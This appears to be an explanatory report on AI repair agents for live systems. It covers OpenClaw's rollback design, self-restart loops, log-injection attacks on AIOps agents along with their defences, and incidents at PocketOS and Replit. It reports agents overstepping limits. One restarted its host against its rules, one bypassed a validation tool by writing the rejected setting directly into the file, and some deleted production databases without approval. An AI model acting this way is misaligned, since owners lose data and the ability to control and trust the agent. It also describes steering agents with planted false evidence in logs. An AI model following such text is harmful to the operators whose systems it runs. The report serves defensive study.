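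The saved configuration must also be compatible with the program version that reads it. OpenClaw records in its configuration file which version last changed it, and an older version will not start the gateway service with a newer file. A supervisor that rolls back only the program would therefore turn a bad update into a complete outage. An old configuration can also fail with a newer program. OpenClaw supports conversion only from formats written by releases since 1 July 2026, so a current version may be unable to use a copy from the spring. Saving the configuration together with the program version avoids both problems.

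A rollback can still fail after the old program and settings are restored, because the data may have changed. Suppose that a new version of the booking site splits each customer's name into two database columns and deletes the original column. Restoring last week's program and settings leaves this week's database in place, so the old program fails when it tries to read the deleted column. The developers could have avoided this by keeping the old column until they were sure of the new version.

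Leaving the data alone is often the right choice, since it keeps the 25 new bookings that restoring a snapshot would have erased. But the restored discount applies only from 10:00, so somebody still has to find the bookings made since 9:20 and refund the difference. If the agent deleted the unfinished bookings, restoring a configuration file will not bring them back, but a backup will, as long as the agent could not delete that too.

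### OpenClaw stops restoring the file by itself

OpenClaw used to restore its configuration file automatically when the file failed validation, lost an essential setting or shrank sharply. According to an earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the gateway set the broken file aside, restored the last good copy and logged the reason. It also warned the AI agent running on the gateway, so that the agent would not "blindly rewrite" the restored file.

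The only exception was when all the errors concerned plugins. The gateway then kept the current file and reported the problem, because a mismatch in one plugin should not roll back a user's other settings.

OpenClaw changed this policy with version 2026.5.3, in early May 2026. According to the release note, an invalid configuration now "fails closed", meaning that the gateway refuses it instead of replacing it with the saved copy. This applies both at startup and when someone edits the file while the gateway is running. Only the repair command, "openclaw doctor --fix", restores the saved copy.

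The release note gives no reason beyond failing closed. The earlier documentation suggests a few others, though it is only an inference that any of them persuaded the developers. An automatic restore could discard changes that the user wanted, and the exception for plugins covered only some of those cases. The warning to the agent suggests that the agent and the gateway might keep overwriting each other's version. The flaw in file permissions had also affected the recovery code only a few versions earlier.

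The new policy gives the owner more control but less uptime. Under the old one, the owner would have lost some recent settings after a typing error at night, but the gateway would have kept running. Now the gateway stays down until someone runs the command, though no setting changes without the owner's knowledge. An outage may well be the smaller harm for a personal assistant that holds passwords and can send messages, but it may not be for a shop that loses sales every minute while it is down.

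An error can also take longer to have an effect than before. If someone saves an invalid file while the gateway is running, the gateway ignores it and continues with the settings it last accepted. It passes its health checks until its next restart, which may come days later and for an unrelated reason. It then fails to start and exits with code 78. A supervisor could use this code to tell a bad configuration from an ordinary crash, skip the repeated restarts, and immediately alert a person or run the repair command.

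Some owners have effectively kept the automatic restore by using the openclaw-self-healing add-on. It runs "doctor --fix" by itself after repeated crashes, so it can trigger the step that the developers had reserved for an explicit command. That command can also break valid settings. According to ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw v2026.5.6* (2026), the version released two days after the policy change rewrote the settings of users who sign in to OpenAI's models with a ChatGPT account. Some of them could no longer log in, and the project partly withdrew the repair a day later.

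According to OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks*, the command saves the broken file next to the restored one, and OpenClaw keeps the latest 32 such copies. If the command cannot save the broken file, it leaves the active file unchanged. From a saved copy, the owner can compare the two versions and restore only the settings she meant to change, which at the booking site would be a single line.

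## What goes wrong when the agent repairs the system it runs on?

The repair agent at the booking site runs outside the site, so it keeps working while the site is down. An assistant on OpenClaw, by contrast, receives its requests through the gateway and runs its sessions inside it. If someone asks the assistant to repair the gateway, a wrong edit can shut the assistant down before it can correct the mistake.

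### Failures that stop the repair agent too

The agent repairs the gateway but also needs it to run, which creates a circular dependency. The agent also needs a valid key for the model, a network connection and a model provider that is up. If the key has expired, the agent can't run, so it can't read the log entry that reports the problem.

Some repairs require the gateway to be off. *Gateway Restart Behavior* (Cai, 2026) describes one such repair, to the database where OpenClaw keeps its task records. A chat session can't supervise this repair because the session disappears when the gateway stops. Cai recommends that a person do the repair directly, or that a separate program do it and record each phase on disk before taking the gateway down.

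Owners can arrange repairs in three ways. The agent can edit its own live host, a second agent outside the gateway can repair the first, or a supervisor without a model can restart and restore both. openclaw-self-healing combines a supervisor with a second agent. The table is based on what each arrangement needs to run.

| Failure | Agent on its own host | Second agent, same machine | Supervisor without a model |
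|---|---|---|---|
| One chat channel has a wrong setting | Can repair it | Can repair it | Acts only if a check covers that channel |
| The gateway crashes | Stops too | Can restart and repair it | Restarts it |
| A bad configuration keeps the gateway from starting | Stops too | Can correct the file | Can restore a saved copy, if one exists |
| The model provider is down or the key has expired | Stops too | Works only with another provider or key | Still restarts and restores, but can't renew the key |
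| The network is down | Works only with a model on the same machine | Works only with a model on the same machine | Still restarts and restores, but can't send an alert |
| The machine is lost | Stops too | Stops too | Works only from another machine |

A second agent can work on unfamiliar faults, and a supervisor still works when no model is available, so an owner has reason to use both. But a second agent that uses the same provider and API key as the first will fail along with it.

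OpenClaw's *Triage* describes a second agent of this kind. The command "openclaw triage" collects diagnostics and opens a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code, which uses its own login and doesn't need the gateway. Another option runs a single repair turn with whichever configured model still responds. The turn is limited to five minutes and 40 tool calls. Its instructions forbid changing credentials, deleting databases, and starting or stopping services. The file tools enforce a boundary around the installation, but only the prompt limits which commands the agent runs. The agent reports whether it fixed the problem, and OpenClaw then runs its own checks because the agent's claim "is not evidence of resolution".

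When OpenClaw updates, prewritten code acts before a repair agent does. According to the current edition of OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, the updater tests a new version on copies of the configuration and databases while the old gateway keeps running. If the new version fails after the switch and neither the configuration nor the database format has changed, the updater restores the old version and checks it again. If either has changed, a repair agent works on the new version instead. The updater restarts the service after each repair turn, and the agent has no command to do so.

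### An edit that repeats itself

In March 2026, a user of OpenClaw ran into a loop that arises when an agent edits its own host:

1. The user asks the agent to set up a model provider, for instance Zhipu.
2. The agent writes the new configuration.
3. The change makes the gateway restart, which kills the agent before it finishes.
4. The user's message stays in the queue.
5. The restarted gateway runs the agent on that message, and the agent writes the configuration again.

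The report is issue 44705 in OpenClaw's GitHub tracker, summarised in SynapseAI's *Bug* (2026). A coding agent filed it on 13 March for a user. The suggested workarounds are to delete the configuration file after each restart or have the user make the change. The summary includes no log or count of restarts, so it is evidence of how the restart loop works but not of how often it happens. Issue 32348, summarised in SynapseAI's *Gateway restart from within agent session causes SIGTERM crash loop*, describes a similar problem on Linux and recommends restarting the gateway only from outside the agent session.

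Each part of the loop is reasonable on its own. The queue keeps the message so that a crash doesn't lose the request, and the restart applies the new setting. The finished edit was already in the file, but the new run started from the original request and had no instruction to check the file.

A marker on disk breaks the loop. It holds the request's identifier, the intended setting and the number of attempts so far. In the notation used earlier, with F for fixed code and M for the model:

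```
F  when a request arrives, or returns after a restart:
F      if it has a marker and the setting is in place: report, stop
F      if it has had 3 attempts: set it aside, message a person, stop
F      add 1 to its attempts and save the marker on disk
M  write the new configuration
F  restart the gateway
```

The marker must be saved to disk before the edit, because OpenClaw watches its configuration file and may restart as soon as the file changes. If the process dies after saving the marker but before making the edit, the next run finds that the setting is missing and tries again. If the setting never takes effect, the attempt limit stops the retries.

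OpenClaw has used two versions of this method. In an earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, the gateway saved a "restart sentinel" before any restart the agent requested. After the restart, it posted the outcome in the original chat and gave the agent one follow-up turn. The current gateway instead sends an interrupted agent a new message, telling it to check the state of anything in progress before repeating it. This covers any half-finished work, but the model now has to decide whether the edit has already happened. The documentation warns that effects "are not guaranteed exactly once".

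OpenClaw's other limits would slow such a loop without necessarily ending it. The mandatory 30-second pause between restarts still allows up to 120 an hour. A separate breaker trips after three unclean starts within five minutes, but the gateway normally shuts down cleanly when the agent requests a restart, so these restarts probably don't count. The loop reported in March is less likely today mainly because model settings now take effect without a gateway restart.

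Users can also add written instructions to an agent. *OpenClaw Restart Resume* (udaymanish6) tells the agent to schedule a follow-up job outside its current turn before it restarts the gateway, and not to restart if it can't schedule the job. The job then checks the gateway, reports to the user and stops after a limited number of attempts. This works only if the model follows the instructions.

None of these methods helps if the new configuration keeps the gateway from starting, because then no program reads the marker or runs the job.

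### Sixty restarts in 31 minutes

A supervisor can also get into a loop. In *How I Took Myself Offline* (2026), Moto, an AI agent that manages an OpenClaw gateway at West AI Labs, describes an outage on 26 March. At 02:01 Moto restarted its own gateway from a scheduled job, although its rules left restarts to a person named Jason. At 02:37 a nightly update replaced the program on disk but lacked permission to restart it, so the old version kept running for nearly eight hours.

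At 10:18 a new gateway process started. The update had added stricter code for detecting duplicate gateways, and that code killed the old process. systemd restarted the old process, which then killed the new one. The cycle repeated about every 28 seconds, causing roughly 60 restarts in 31 minutes. Each restart registered the gateway's commands with Discord and Telegram again, until Telegram refused further requests for about 20 minutes.

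Moto calls the 02:01 restart the start of the chain of events, but the timeline doesn't show how it led to the rest. The failed restart at 02:37 would have left the old version running in any case. The clearer cause is that two programs had authority over the same process, and neither accounted for the other.

The proposed remedy limits systemd to five starts in 300 seconds. With a restart every 28 seconds, systemd would refuse the sixth start 140 seconds after the first. The gateway would still be down, but it would stay in one state that a person could examine, and it would make far fewer requests to Telegram.

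Moto concludes that an agent can't judge whether restarting its own host is safe, because it doesn't know what updates are coming or what the process manager will do. A smarter model would have the same problem. Moto recommends a human checkpoint for every restart, which West AI Labs is building as a product. A hard-coded check that compared the version on disk with the version in memory could have caught part of this problem.

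### Editing the file after a rejection

*I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, another account by an agent, describes what happened when OpenClaw refused a setting. A user in a Telegram session had asked the agent to send a link to a WhatsApp group, but OpenClaw doesn't let Telegram sessions write to WhatsApp. The agent reports that it tried to go through another agent's session, first politely and then more firmly, and then through a sub-agent. None of these attempts worked.

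The agent then found an example in OpenClaw's documentation of a setting that permits such messages. It submitted the setting twice through the configuration tool, which rejected it both times as invalid. The agent assumed the tool was too strict, so it wrote the setting into the file with a Python script and restarted the gateway, which wouldn't start properly.

The user ran "openclaw doctor --fix", which removed the setting. The gateway came up for about three seconds and crashed again with the same error, because the setting was back in the file. The agent said its own session still held the bad configuration and had written it back. The user then stopped the gateway, deleted 11 lines by hand and started it again. The setting was valid but belonged one level higher in the file. Once the agent looked up the correct place, the tool accepted the change and the message went through.

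This is a single incident, and the agent that caused it wrote the only account. The explanation for the second crash in particular is plausible but not supported by any log. If it is right, a supervisor must stop every process that can write to the configuration before restoring a copy.

The validation worked, but it covered only one of the ways the agent could edit the file. The running gateway now ignores invalid direct edits too, but validation still accepts any well-formed setting, even if the agent wasn't authorized to change it.

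### A list of forbidden settings that fell behind

OpenClaw's gateway gives agents a tool for changing the gateway's configuration. Some settings are meant for the operator alone, so a separate guard kept a denylist of those settings and rejected any change to them. Two security advisories in 2026 describe how this guard failed.

According to GitHub Advisory Database entry GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc (*OpenClaw*, 2026), the list of settings the model was barred from changing left out several of the operator's. These included the sandbox policy, which limits what an agent's commands can reach, and settings for plugins and gateway access. A model under an attacker's influence could therefore loosen its own restrictions if it had access to the tool for changing settings, which OpenClaw reserves for the owner. Version 2026.4.20 added the missing settings to the list.

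The longer list was still incomplete. The second advisory, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, came out on 5 May, ten days after the first. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that people maintained the list by hand and that it had not kept up with the software's settings. Version 2026.4.23 replaced it with an allowlist, which lets the agent change a few prompt and model settings and whether it replies only when mentioned. The tool rejects all other changes.

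A program might have 200 settings and a denylist that correctly names the 40 sensitive ones. If an update adds ten settings, three of them sensitive, and nobody changes the list, the agent can change the three sensitive ones. The omission may go unnoticed because nothing stops working. An allowlist would block all ten new settings. The agent would be unable to change the seven harmless ones until someone added them to the list, and users would probably complain about that.

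The first advisory has a severity score of 6.0 out of 10. The second, which has the same title (GitLab Advisory Database, 2026), has a score of 8.8. The scores use different versions of the scoring system, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse the second flaw was. Neither advisory reports that anyone exploited the flaw.

A change of this kind survives a restart because it is in the configuration file. A gateway with a weakened sandbox policy still starts normally and passes its health checks, so the weakened policy could also have been saved in the known-good copy.

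The allowlist also limits self-repair, because an agent can no longer use this tool to correct the gateway's port or encryption settings, even when that is the right repair. The second advisory justifies this restriction by stating that the model "is not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's security design.

### EvoUndo: no change without a way back

A looser rule would let an agent change the software around it if it first proves that the change can be undone. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on simulated versions of that software, which includes settings, tools, files and middleware (the chain of small programs that each request passes through).

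The agent must supply more than the change itself, m. It also writes a program w that records the earlier values, a program u that undoes the change, and a list of everything the change affects. Starting from a state s, the undo has to satisfy:

u(m(s), w(s)) ≃ s

The sign ≃ means that the restored state matches the original except in details that don't matter, such as timestamps. The record is necessary because the correct undo depends on the starting state. If a change sets a timeout to 60 seconds, the undo should set it back to 30 if that was the old value, but delete the setting if it didn't exist before.

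EvoUndo runs each change and its undo from many starting states. In the main experiment, an undo had to work from all 10 practice states, at least 19 of 20 hidden states similar to those, and at least 19 of 20 hidden states with a different structure. Separate code determined what each change had affected. When given 300 deliberately incomplete lists of these effects, it detected every omission.

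The model gpt-oss-120b proposed one change for each of 600 tasks. Of these, 478 worked, but 197 of the 478 (41%) had no working undo. Of those 197, 75 came from the 100 middleware tasks and none were plain configuration changes. The model then had up to four attempts to write a better undo for each.

| Working undos, out of 197 | General feedback | Feedback with exact locations |
|---|---|---|
| Original undo commands | 0 | 38 |
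| Larger set of undo commands | 180 | 167 |

The original commands could not restore the order of a list or the contents of a file. With those commands, ordinary code that had full information about each state could build a working undo for only 48 of the 197 cases, compared with 191 with the larger set of commands. Most of the failures therefore came from missing commands rather than poor reasoning by the model. With the larger set and general feedback, 461 of the 478 useful changes had a working undo. The drop from 180 to 167 with more detailed feedback did not recur with a second model, Qwen3.8-27B.

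On 300 new tasks, stricter testing with 20 practice states instead of 2 cut wrongly accepted undos from 16.8% to none, but it also lowered the success rate from 49.7% to 35.0%.

In a direct comparison, EvoUndo did worse than a simpler method that saves the old values of whatever a change touches and restores them later. Each task was to undo one change while keeping a later, legitimate one. When the two changes affected different parts of the software, the simpler method succeeded in all 300 tasks and EvoUndo's programs in 243. When both affected the same part, the simpler method succeeded in 159 tasks and EvoUndo's programs in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the simpler method failed. Restoring a snapshot of everything always failed because it also erased the later change.

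For an ordinary settings file, an owner should save the old values rather than write a program to undo changes. An undo program might be worth writing for things that can't be copied and restored, such as an open network connection, but Sah and colleagues have not shown an advantage there. Their tests also leave out other companies' services and effects that no program can reverse.

The undo program can always run in these tests. On a live gateway, a bad change may keep the gateway from starting again, and an agent that runs on the gateway then can't run the undo program it wrote. A program outside the gateway has to store the undo program and run it.

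### What to keep out of the agent's reach

These cases point to five things that a repair agent should be unable to change.

| Out of reach | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The supervisor | The agent stops it, or sets up a second one that works against it |
| The saved copies | A broken configuration replaces the last one that worked |
| The success check | The agent weakens the check until its repair passes |
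| The log of its actions | The only record of what it changed is lost or wrong |
| Its own permissions | The agent gains access to the other four |

An instruction is not enough to protect these parts. Moto restarted the gateway despite a rule against doing so. The owner should put the parts under a different account on the machine, or on another machine, so that the operating system blocks the agent's changes. The agent can still read the log and the results of the check, which it may need for its diagnosis.

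Permissions are easy to widen by accident. After the outage in March, West AI Labs gave the gateway's account passwordless administrator control of services so that the nightly update could restart the gateway. If the agent runs under the same account and nothing narrows the permission, it can stop any service on the machine, including a supervisor. A safer permission would apply only to the update program and allow it only to restart the gateway. When the report on the outage was written, the planned limit of five starts was not yet in place.

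With these parts separated, the agent submits a new configuration instead of installing it. A change to the gateway's port could then go as follows:

1. The supervisor checks that the agent may change this setting and that the file is valid.
2. It saves the current file and a marker for the request, and adds an entry to the log.
3. It stops the gateway, installs the new file and starts the gateway again.
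4. It runs the success check from outside.
5. If the check fails, it stops the gateway, restores the saved file and starts the gateway with that.
6. It gives the agent the result. After three failed attempts, it sets the request aside and alerts a person.

The agent can still propose a wrong port in this arrangement, but the gateway can recover even if that mistake stops the agent. The supervisor needs no model, key or network for steps 1 to 5. Given what happened at West AI Labs, it should also be the only program allowed to restart the gateway.

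The drawback is that the agent can't repair the parts that protect the service. If the success check is broken, the supervisor will reject every good repair until a person corrects the check. The supervisor can also crash. systemd can restart it, and a program on another machine can raise an alert if the supervisor stops responding, but the last safeguard has to be a person.

The alert needs its own route to that person. An OpenClaw gateway normally delivers messages through channels such as Discord and Telegram, so when it is down, it can't send an alert through them. At West AI Labs, both channels had failed by 10:07, before the restarts began, and Jason noticed at 10:49 that the agent was gone.

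## Can an attacker steer a repair through the logs?

Keeping the supervisor and the saved copies out of the agent's reach protects them from the agent's mistakes. But the agent still chooses repairs based on what it reads in the logs, and strangers write part of every log on a public service. In tests, researchers have made agents choose harmful repairs by planting text in the logs, and the text that worked best looked like an ordinary explanation of a fault.

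### Text that strangers put in the log

An attacker can put text into the booking site's logs without an account. When someone requests a page that doesn't exist, the site logs the address they requested. When a login fails, it logs the user name they typed. Many web servers also record the name of the visitor's browser, which the visitor can set to any text. Causing an error often works too, because programs tend to log the input that caused it.

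Log injection means placing text in a log to mislead a model that reads it, or to make the text look like an instruction. An engineer would probably skip over an odd user name in a log, but a language model receives the log in the same prompt as its instructions and can't reliably tell the two apart.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes cloud logs as "partly adversary authored" because providers copy file names and browser names exactly as the client sent them. OpenClaw's gateway had this weakness until February 2026, but the agent refused to act on the planted text in Eye Security's test (*Log Poisoning in OpenClaw*, 2026). Tenable (2025) used a request header to steer Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google product that explains logs. Google has since fixed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek.

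Error trackers, which collect error reports from running programs, have the same problem. The Hacker News (2026) describes a demonstration in which an outsider sent a fake report to the tracker Sentry. A developer had asked a coding agent to fix open errors, and the agent read the report and ran the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. A loop that only proposes code changes is exposed too, because the harm can happen before anyone sees a pull request.

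According to slides from Black Hat Asia 2026, such text has turned up in real attacks, but the example they give targets security analysis, not repair.

### Orders and false evidence

An attacker can plant text in the logs that is written as an order, such as to disregard earlier instructions. The planted text can also describe a false cause for the fault and recommend a fix. Suppose a planted line in the booking site's log says that the current database version caused the failed pages and recommends an older one. An agent that accepts this explanation installs the older version, which has a known security hole, and the attacker uses the hole to get in. The agent is still following its instructions, which were to find a cause and remove it.

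In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of text. They used three applications from AIOpsLab, two types of agent, and the models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents could read telemetry (logs, performance figures and traces) and run commands. The simulated attacker could reach only the public side of each application and knew nothing about the agent.

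The attacker planted text in the telemetry by sending requests that caused errors. When there were more than 100 errors in a minute, they also set off the alert that started the agent. Each attack was meant to cause one of three repairs: adding an untrusted software source, going back to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting.

The agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair in about 90% of 180 runs. Even the most resistant combination, a Flash agent with GPT-4.1, did so in 82% of its runs. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false evidence with ten well-known kinds of injected instruction, none worked, even in the setting easiest to attack. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 54% of those runs and ignored it in most of the others.

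Of the 20 failed attacks, 13 were on the hotel application, where an attacker could plant text only in recorded web addresses. The encoding of spaces and punctuation in those addresses garbled the text.

The agents also added details of their own, which make a false diagnosis more convincing to anyone who reviews it. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and put it in its diagnosis.

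The applications had no real fault, so the agents had no true cause to weigh against the planted one. A real fault might lower the attack's success rate, but perhaps not by much, because the agents in SREGym often settled on the first plausible anomaly even when nobody was trying to mislead them. An attacker also doesn't have to wait for a real fault, since a burst of bad requests can trigger the agent.

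### Getting the agent to do nothing

An attacker who has already broken in may prefer that nobody responds. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied this case in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, using gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a security analyst. The model classified log entries as harmful or harmless, summarised them, and recommended a remedy. Each condition used 200 artificial logs, 120 of which recorded an attack and contained planted text.

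They tried four kinds of text: plain orders, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and orders disguised as encoded data. They combined each with four defence modes:

1. The naive mode put the log straight into the prompt.
2. The structured mode marked each field and told the model that the contents were data, not instructions.
3. The sanitised mode also deleted suspicious keywords.
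4. The constrained mode used the marked fields and limited the answer to a fixed form, which for remedies meant one of three prepared sentences.

For remedies, an attack succeeded if the model recommended no action or advised against escalation. For summaries, it succeeded if the model left out the attack, followed the planted text or judged the activity harmless.

| Defence mode | Remedies: average | Remedies: best attack | Summaries: average | Summaries: best attack |
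|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 21% | 39% | 38% | 96% |
| Structured | 13% | 37% | 31% | 75% |
| Sanitised | 9% | 21% | 19% | 35% |
| Constrained | 8% | 20% | 16% | 38% |

The averages understate the risk because they include plain orders and disguised ones, which rarely worked. An attacker would choose one of the other two kinds of attack. Marking the fields did little against text that imitated the log's structure, which still succeeded in 37% of the remedy cases.

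The remedy figures come closest to measuring a repair loop, but the model had no tools and changed nothing. The summary figures matter when a model summarizes the log for another model or an engineer, because an attack missing from the summary is unlikely to get a response.

### How far one model's results carry over

The percentages for gpt-4o-mini are a poor guide to other models. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight larger or newer models cloud logs containing planted commands, many presented as official repair steps. The models had tools for running commands, but the test code intercepted each command before it took effect. Each model went through 160 trials.

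| Model | Ran the planted command exactly |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |

Newer models generally resisted attacks better, but Sonnet did better than Opus, the larger model from the same company. In 19% of trials, Sonnet also ran other commands that Shah's code classed as dangerous, compared with none of 50 trials on harmless logs. In one pattern, Gemini removed the obviously malicious part of a planted command and ran the rest.

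Even a score of zero leaves room for doubt. With 160 trials, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. If an attacker could make 50 independent attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.977⁵⁰ = 69%

The pattern in the Watchtower results is more likely to hold than the numbers. Plain orders failed there and in the test by Pasquini and colleagues, while text that resembled normal operations worked in all three studies. Models from late 2026 may well resist much better, but these studies don't include them. LogJack also tested planted commands, which a model can learn to distrust, but a false explanation is harder to reject because the agent needs explanations to do its work.

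### Removing what strangers wrote

Filters that look for malicious prompts caught little of the planted text. Two of the three that Pasquini and colleagues tried caught none of it, and the third caught 15%. In LogJack, Microsoft's filter flagged one of 32 planted texts and Google's flagged none, though both flagged the same texts outside a log. Koetzle and Pasquini explain in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* that such filters miss false evidence because it differs too much from the attacks they were trained on.

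A more reliable method is to separate the fields that the system writes from those that clients supply. Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes the second kind before the agent sees them. Before the agent goes into use, the defence prepares a list of what to remove:

1. A program sends a unique marker word through every public input it can find.
2. It searches the telemetry for the marker, which shows where outside text can appear.
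3. A language model writes a pattern for each such entry, and fixed code tests that the pattern picks out the outside text.

When the agent later requests telemetry, fixed code replaces the outside text with a label:

```
before  09:31:07 WARN login failed: no user "anna.k"
after   09:31:07 WARN login failed: no user "User#12"
```

The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. The original log stays intact for engineers.

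None of the repeated attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield in place. To see whether the agent lost useful information, Pasquini and colleagues ran it on 12 ordinary tasks, three times each. It passed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. But the tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a client typed. If an apostrophe in a guest's name crashes the booking program, the label hides the apostrophe. Fixed code could add a description of the name, such as its length and the kinds of characters in it.

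The method also misses any input that the setup didn't find, including any that a later release adds, so the owner has to repeat the setup after each change. It removes only text, so an attacker can still cause real errors, which the system will record accurately in its own fields.

If the agent needs the outside text, the loop can keep it with a label showing its source. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend that deterministic code attach the label when a tool returns the data. The code must not rely on the text to identify its source, because an attacker can forge that information. In a test they cite, one planted line caused a check that trusted such text to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

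Trust labels can disappear when a model summarises the log. The summary could inherit the lowest trust level of any line it covers, but then one line from a stranger makes the whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

The loop should also remove or label outside text before it shortens the log. The log-shortening methods described earlier favour lines with words such as "error" and lines that don't appear in successful runs. Planted text will often meet both conditions, so shortening the log first could increase the proportion of planted text in what the agent reads.

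### Limiting what a misled agent can do

The other defences are designed on the assumption that some planted text will get through. One replaces the command line with a few fixed types of action, such as restarting a named service or restoring a saved configuration. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, recommends narrow tools of this kind, with checks outside the model before every change.

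Limiting the agent to fixed actions would have blocked the untrusted software source in the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, provided that no action could add such a source. Rollback to a vulnerable version is harder to block, because rollback is a normal repair. It was also the goal the attacker achieved most often, at 93%. The supervisor could allow rollback only to listed versions and remove a version from the list once someone finds a security hole in it. Even then, an attacker could provoke needless restarts or persuade the agent to do nothing. In the Watchtower tests, false claims of authority led to inaction in 20% of cases, even though the model could choose only among three prepared sentences.

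Another defence is to require a second source of evidence. Under the survey's rule, log text that users can influence may suggest a hypothesis but must not lead to a change without an independent check. If a log line gives the database version as the cause, the supervisor can run a test query on the database, or try both versions on a copy of the site.

Two records of the same request don't count as two sources, since one visitor can write to both. The second source also has to provide evidence about the cause. In the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, the performance figures showed a real surge of errors, which was consistent with the planted explanation but didn't show that it was true.

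An attacker may be able to forge the second source too. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs intrusions by comparing several kinds of records. When its developers added forged network records equal to 5% of a day's traffic records, the system's precision fell from 90.4% to 81.7%. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the underlying assumption that at least one trustworthy source must survive the attack.

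The last defence is to use the operating-system limits that protect the supervisor to block the agent from everything else it doesn't need. At the booking site, the agent's account might be able to edit one configuration file and restart one service, with no access to payments or user accounts. An attacker could still steer the agent into setting the wrong port, which would take the site down until the supervisor restored the saved file.

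A stricter repair loop gives the agent that reads the logs no power to change anything. In LogJack, telling the models only to investigate and report cut the rate at which they ran planted commands to below 2% for seven of the eight models, but Llama still ran them in 30% of trials. Removing the tools for making changes would have stopped Llama too. A read-only agent can still pass a false diagnosis to another agent, or to an engineer whose account has far wider permissions.

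## What damage have agents done while trying to fix live systems?

An agent can destroy data even when no attacker has misled it. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to reconstruct: a deleted database at the software company PocketOS, another on the app-building platform Replit, and an outage at AWS. In each, an agent with access to a live system ran into a problem and, by at least one account, deleted part of the system. None of the three involved a full repair loop with a health check, a repair script and a fallback.

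### A credential problem at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

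To do this, the agent needed an API token, which is a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The volume held the live database. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway immediately deleted the volume and its backups, which Crane says took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some new clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

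Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Abdelwahab, giving the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says Railway keeps its own off-site backups of every customer's data in case of disaster, but the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane gives the same figure, which excludes the time he waited before they connected. He says he alerted the chief executive publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and that more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

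Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers, so every token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace or project, but that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both could be partly right. The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not which actions it allows, so a token for the live project might still have been able to delete the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

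*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) gives a different account, in which the agent finds an AWS key, deletes the database, then looks for the backups and deletes those too. The article is based on an interview with the head of a company that sells credential security. Crane and Railway, who disagree about much else, both describe a Railway token and a single request. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because the agent destroyed the backups without looking for them.

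Crane also asked the agent why it had done this. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The agent composed this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, after the event, so it may not describe what led to the command. The token and the request are firmer evidence because Railway confirms both.

Cursor was trying to clear a fault it had encountered during another task, rather than repair a failed service, but repair agents constantly run into such faults. PocketOS lost a live database because Cursor guessed wrongly about a credential, whereas an agent that misread a failed database login in SREGym only failed the task.

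### The rollback that Replit's agent called impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit, whose agent builds and runs apps from plain-language descriptions. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said that it had panicked when database queries came back empty and had run commands without the required human approval. The agent may have taken the empty results for a fault that needed fixing. But this explanation relies only on the agent's own account, and its job was to build an app, so this case is the weakest of the three as evidence about repair.

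Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development deleted data from the production database, and said this should never have been possible. The agent could write to the production database, so the freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent.

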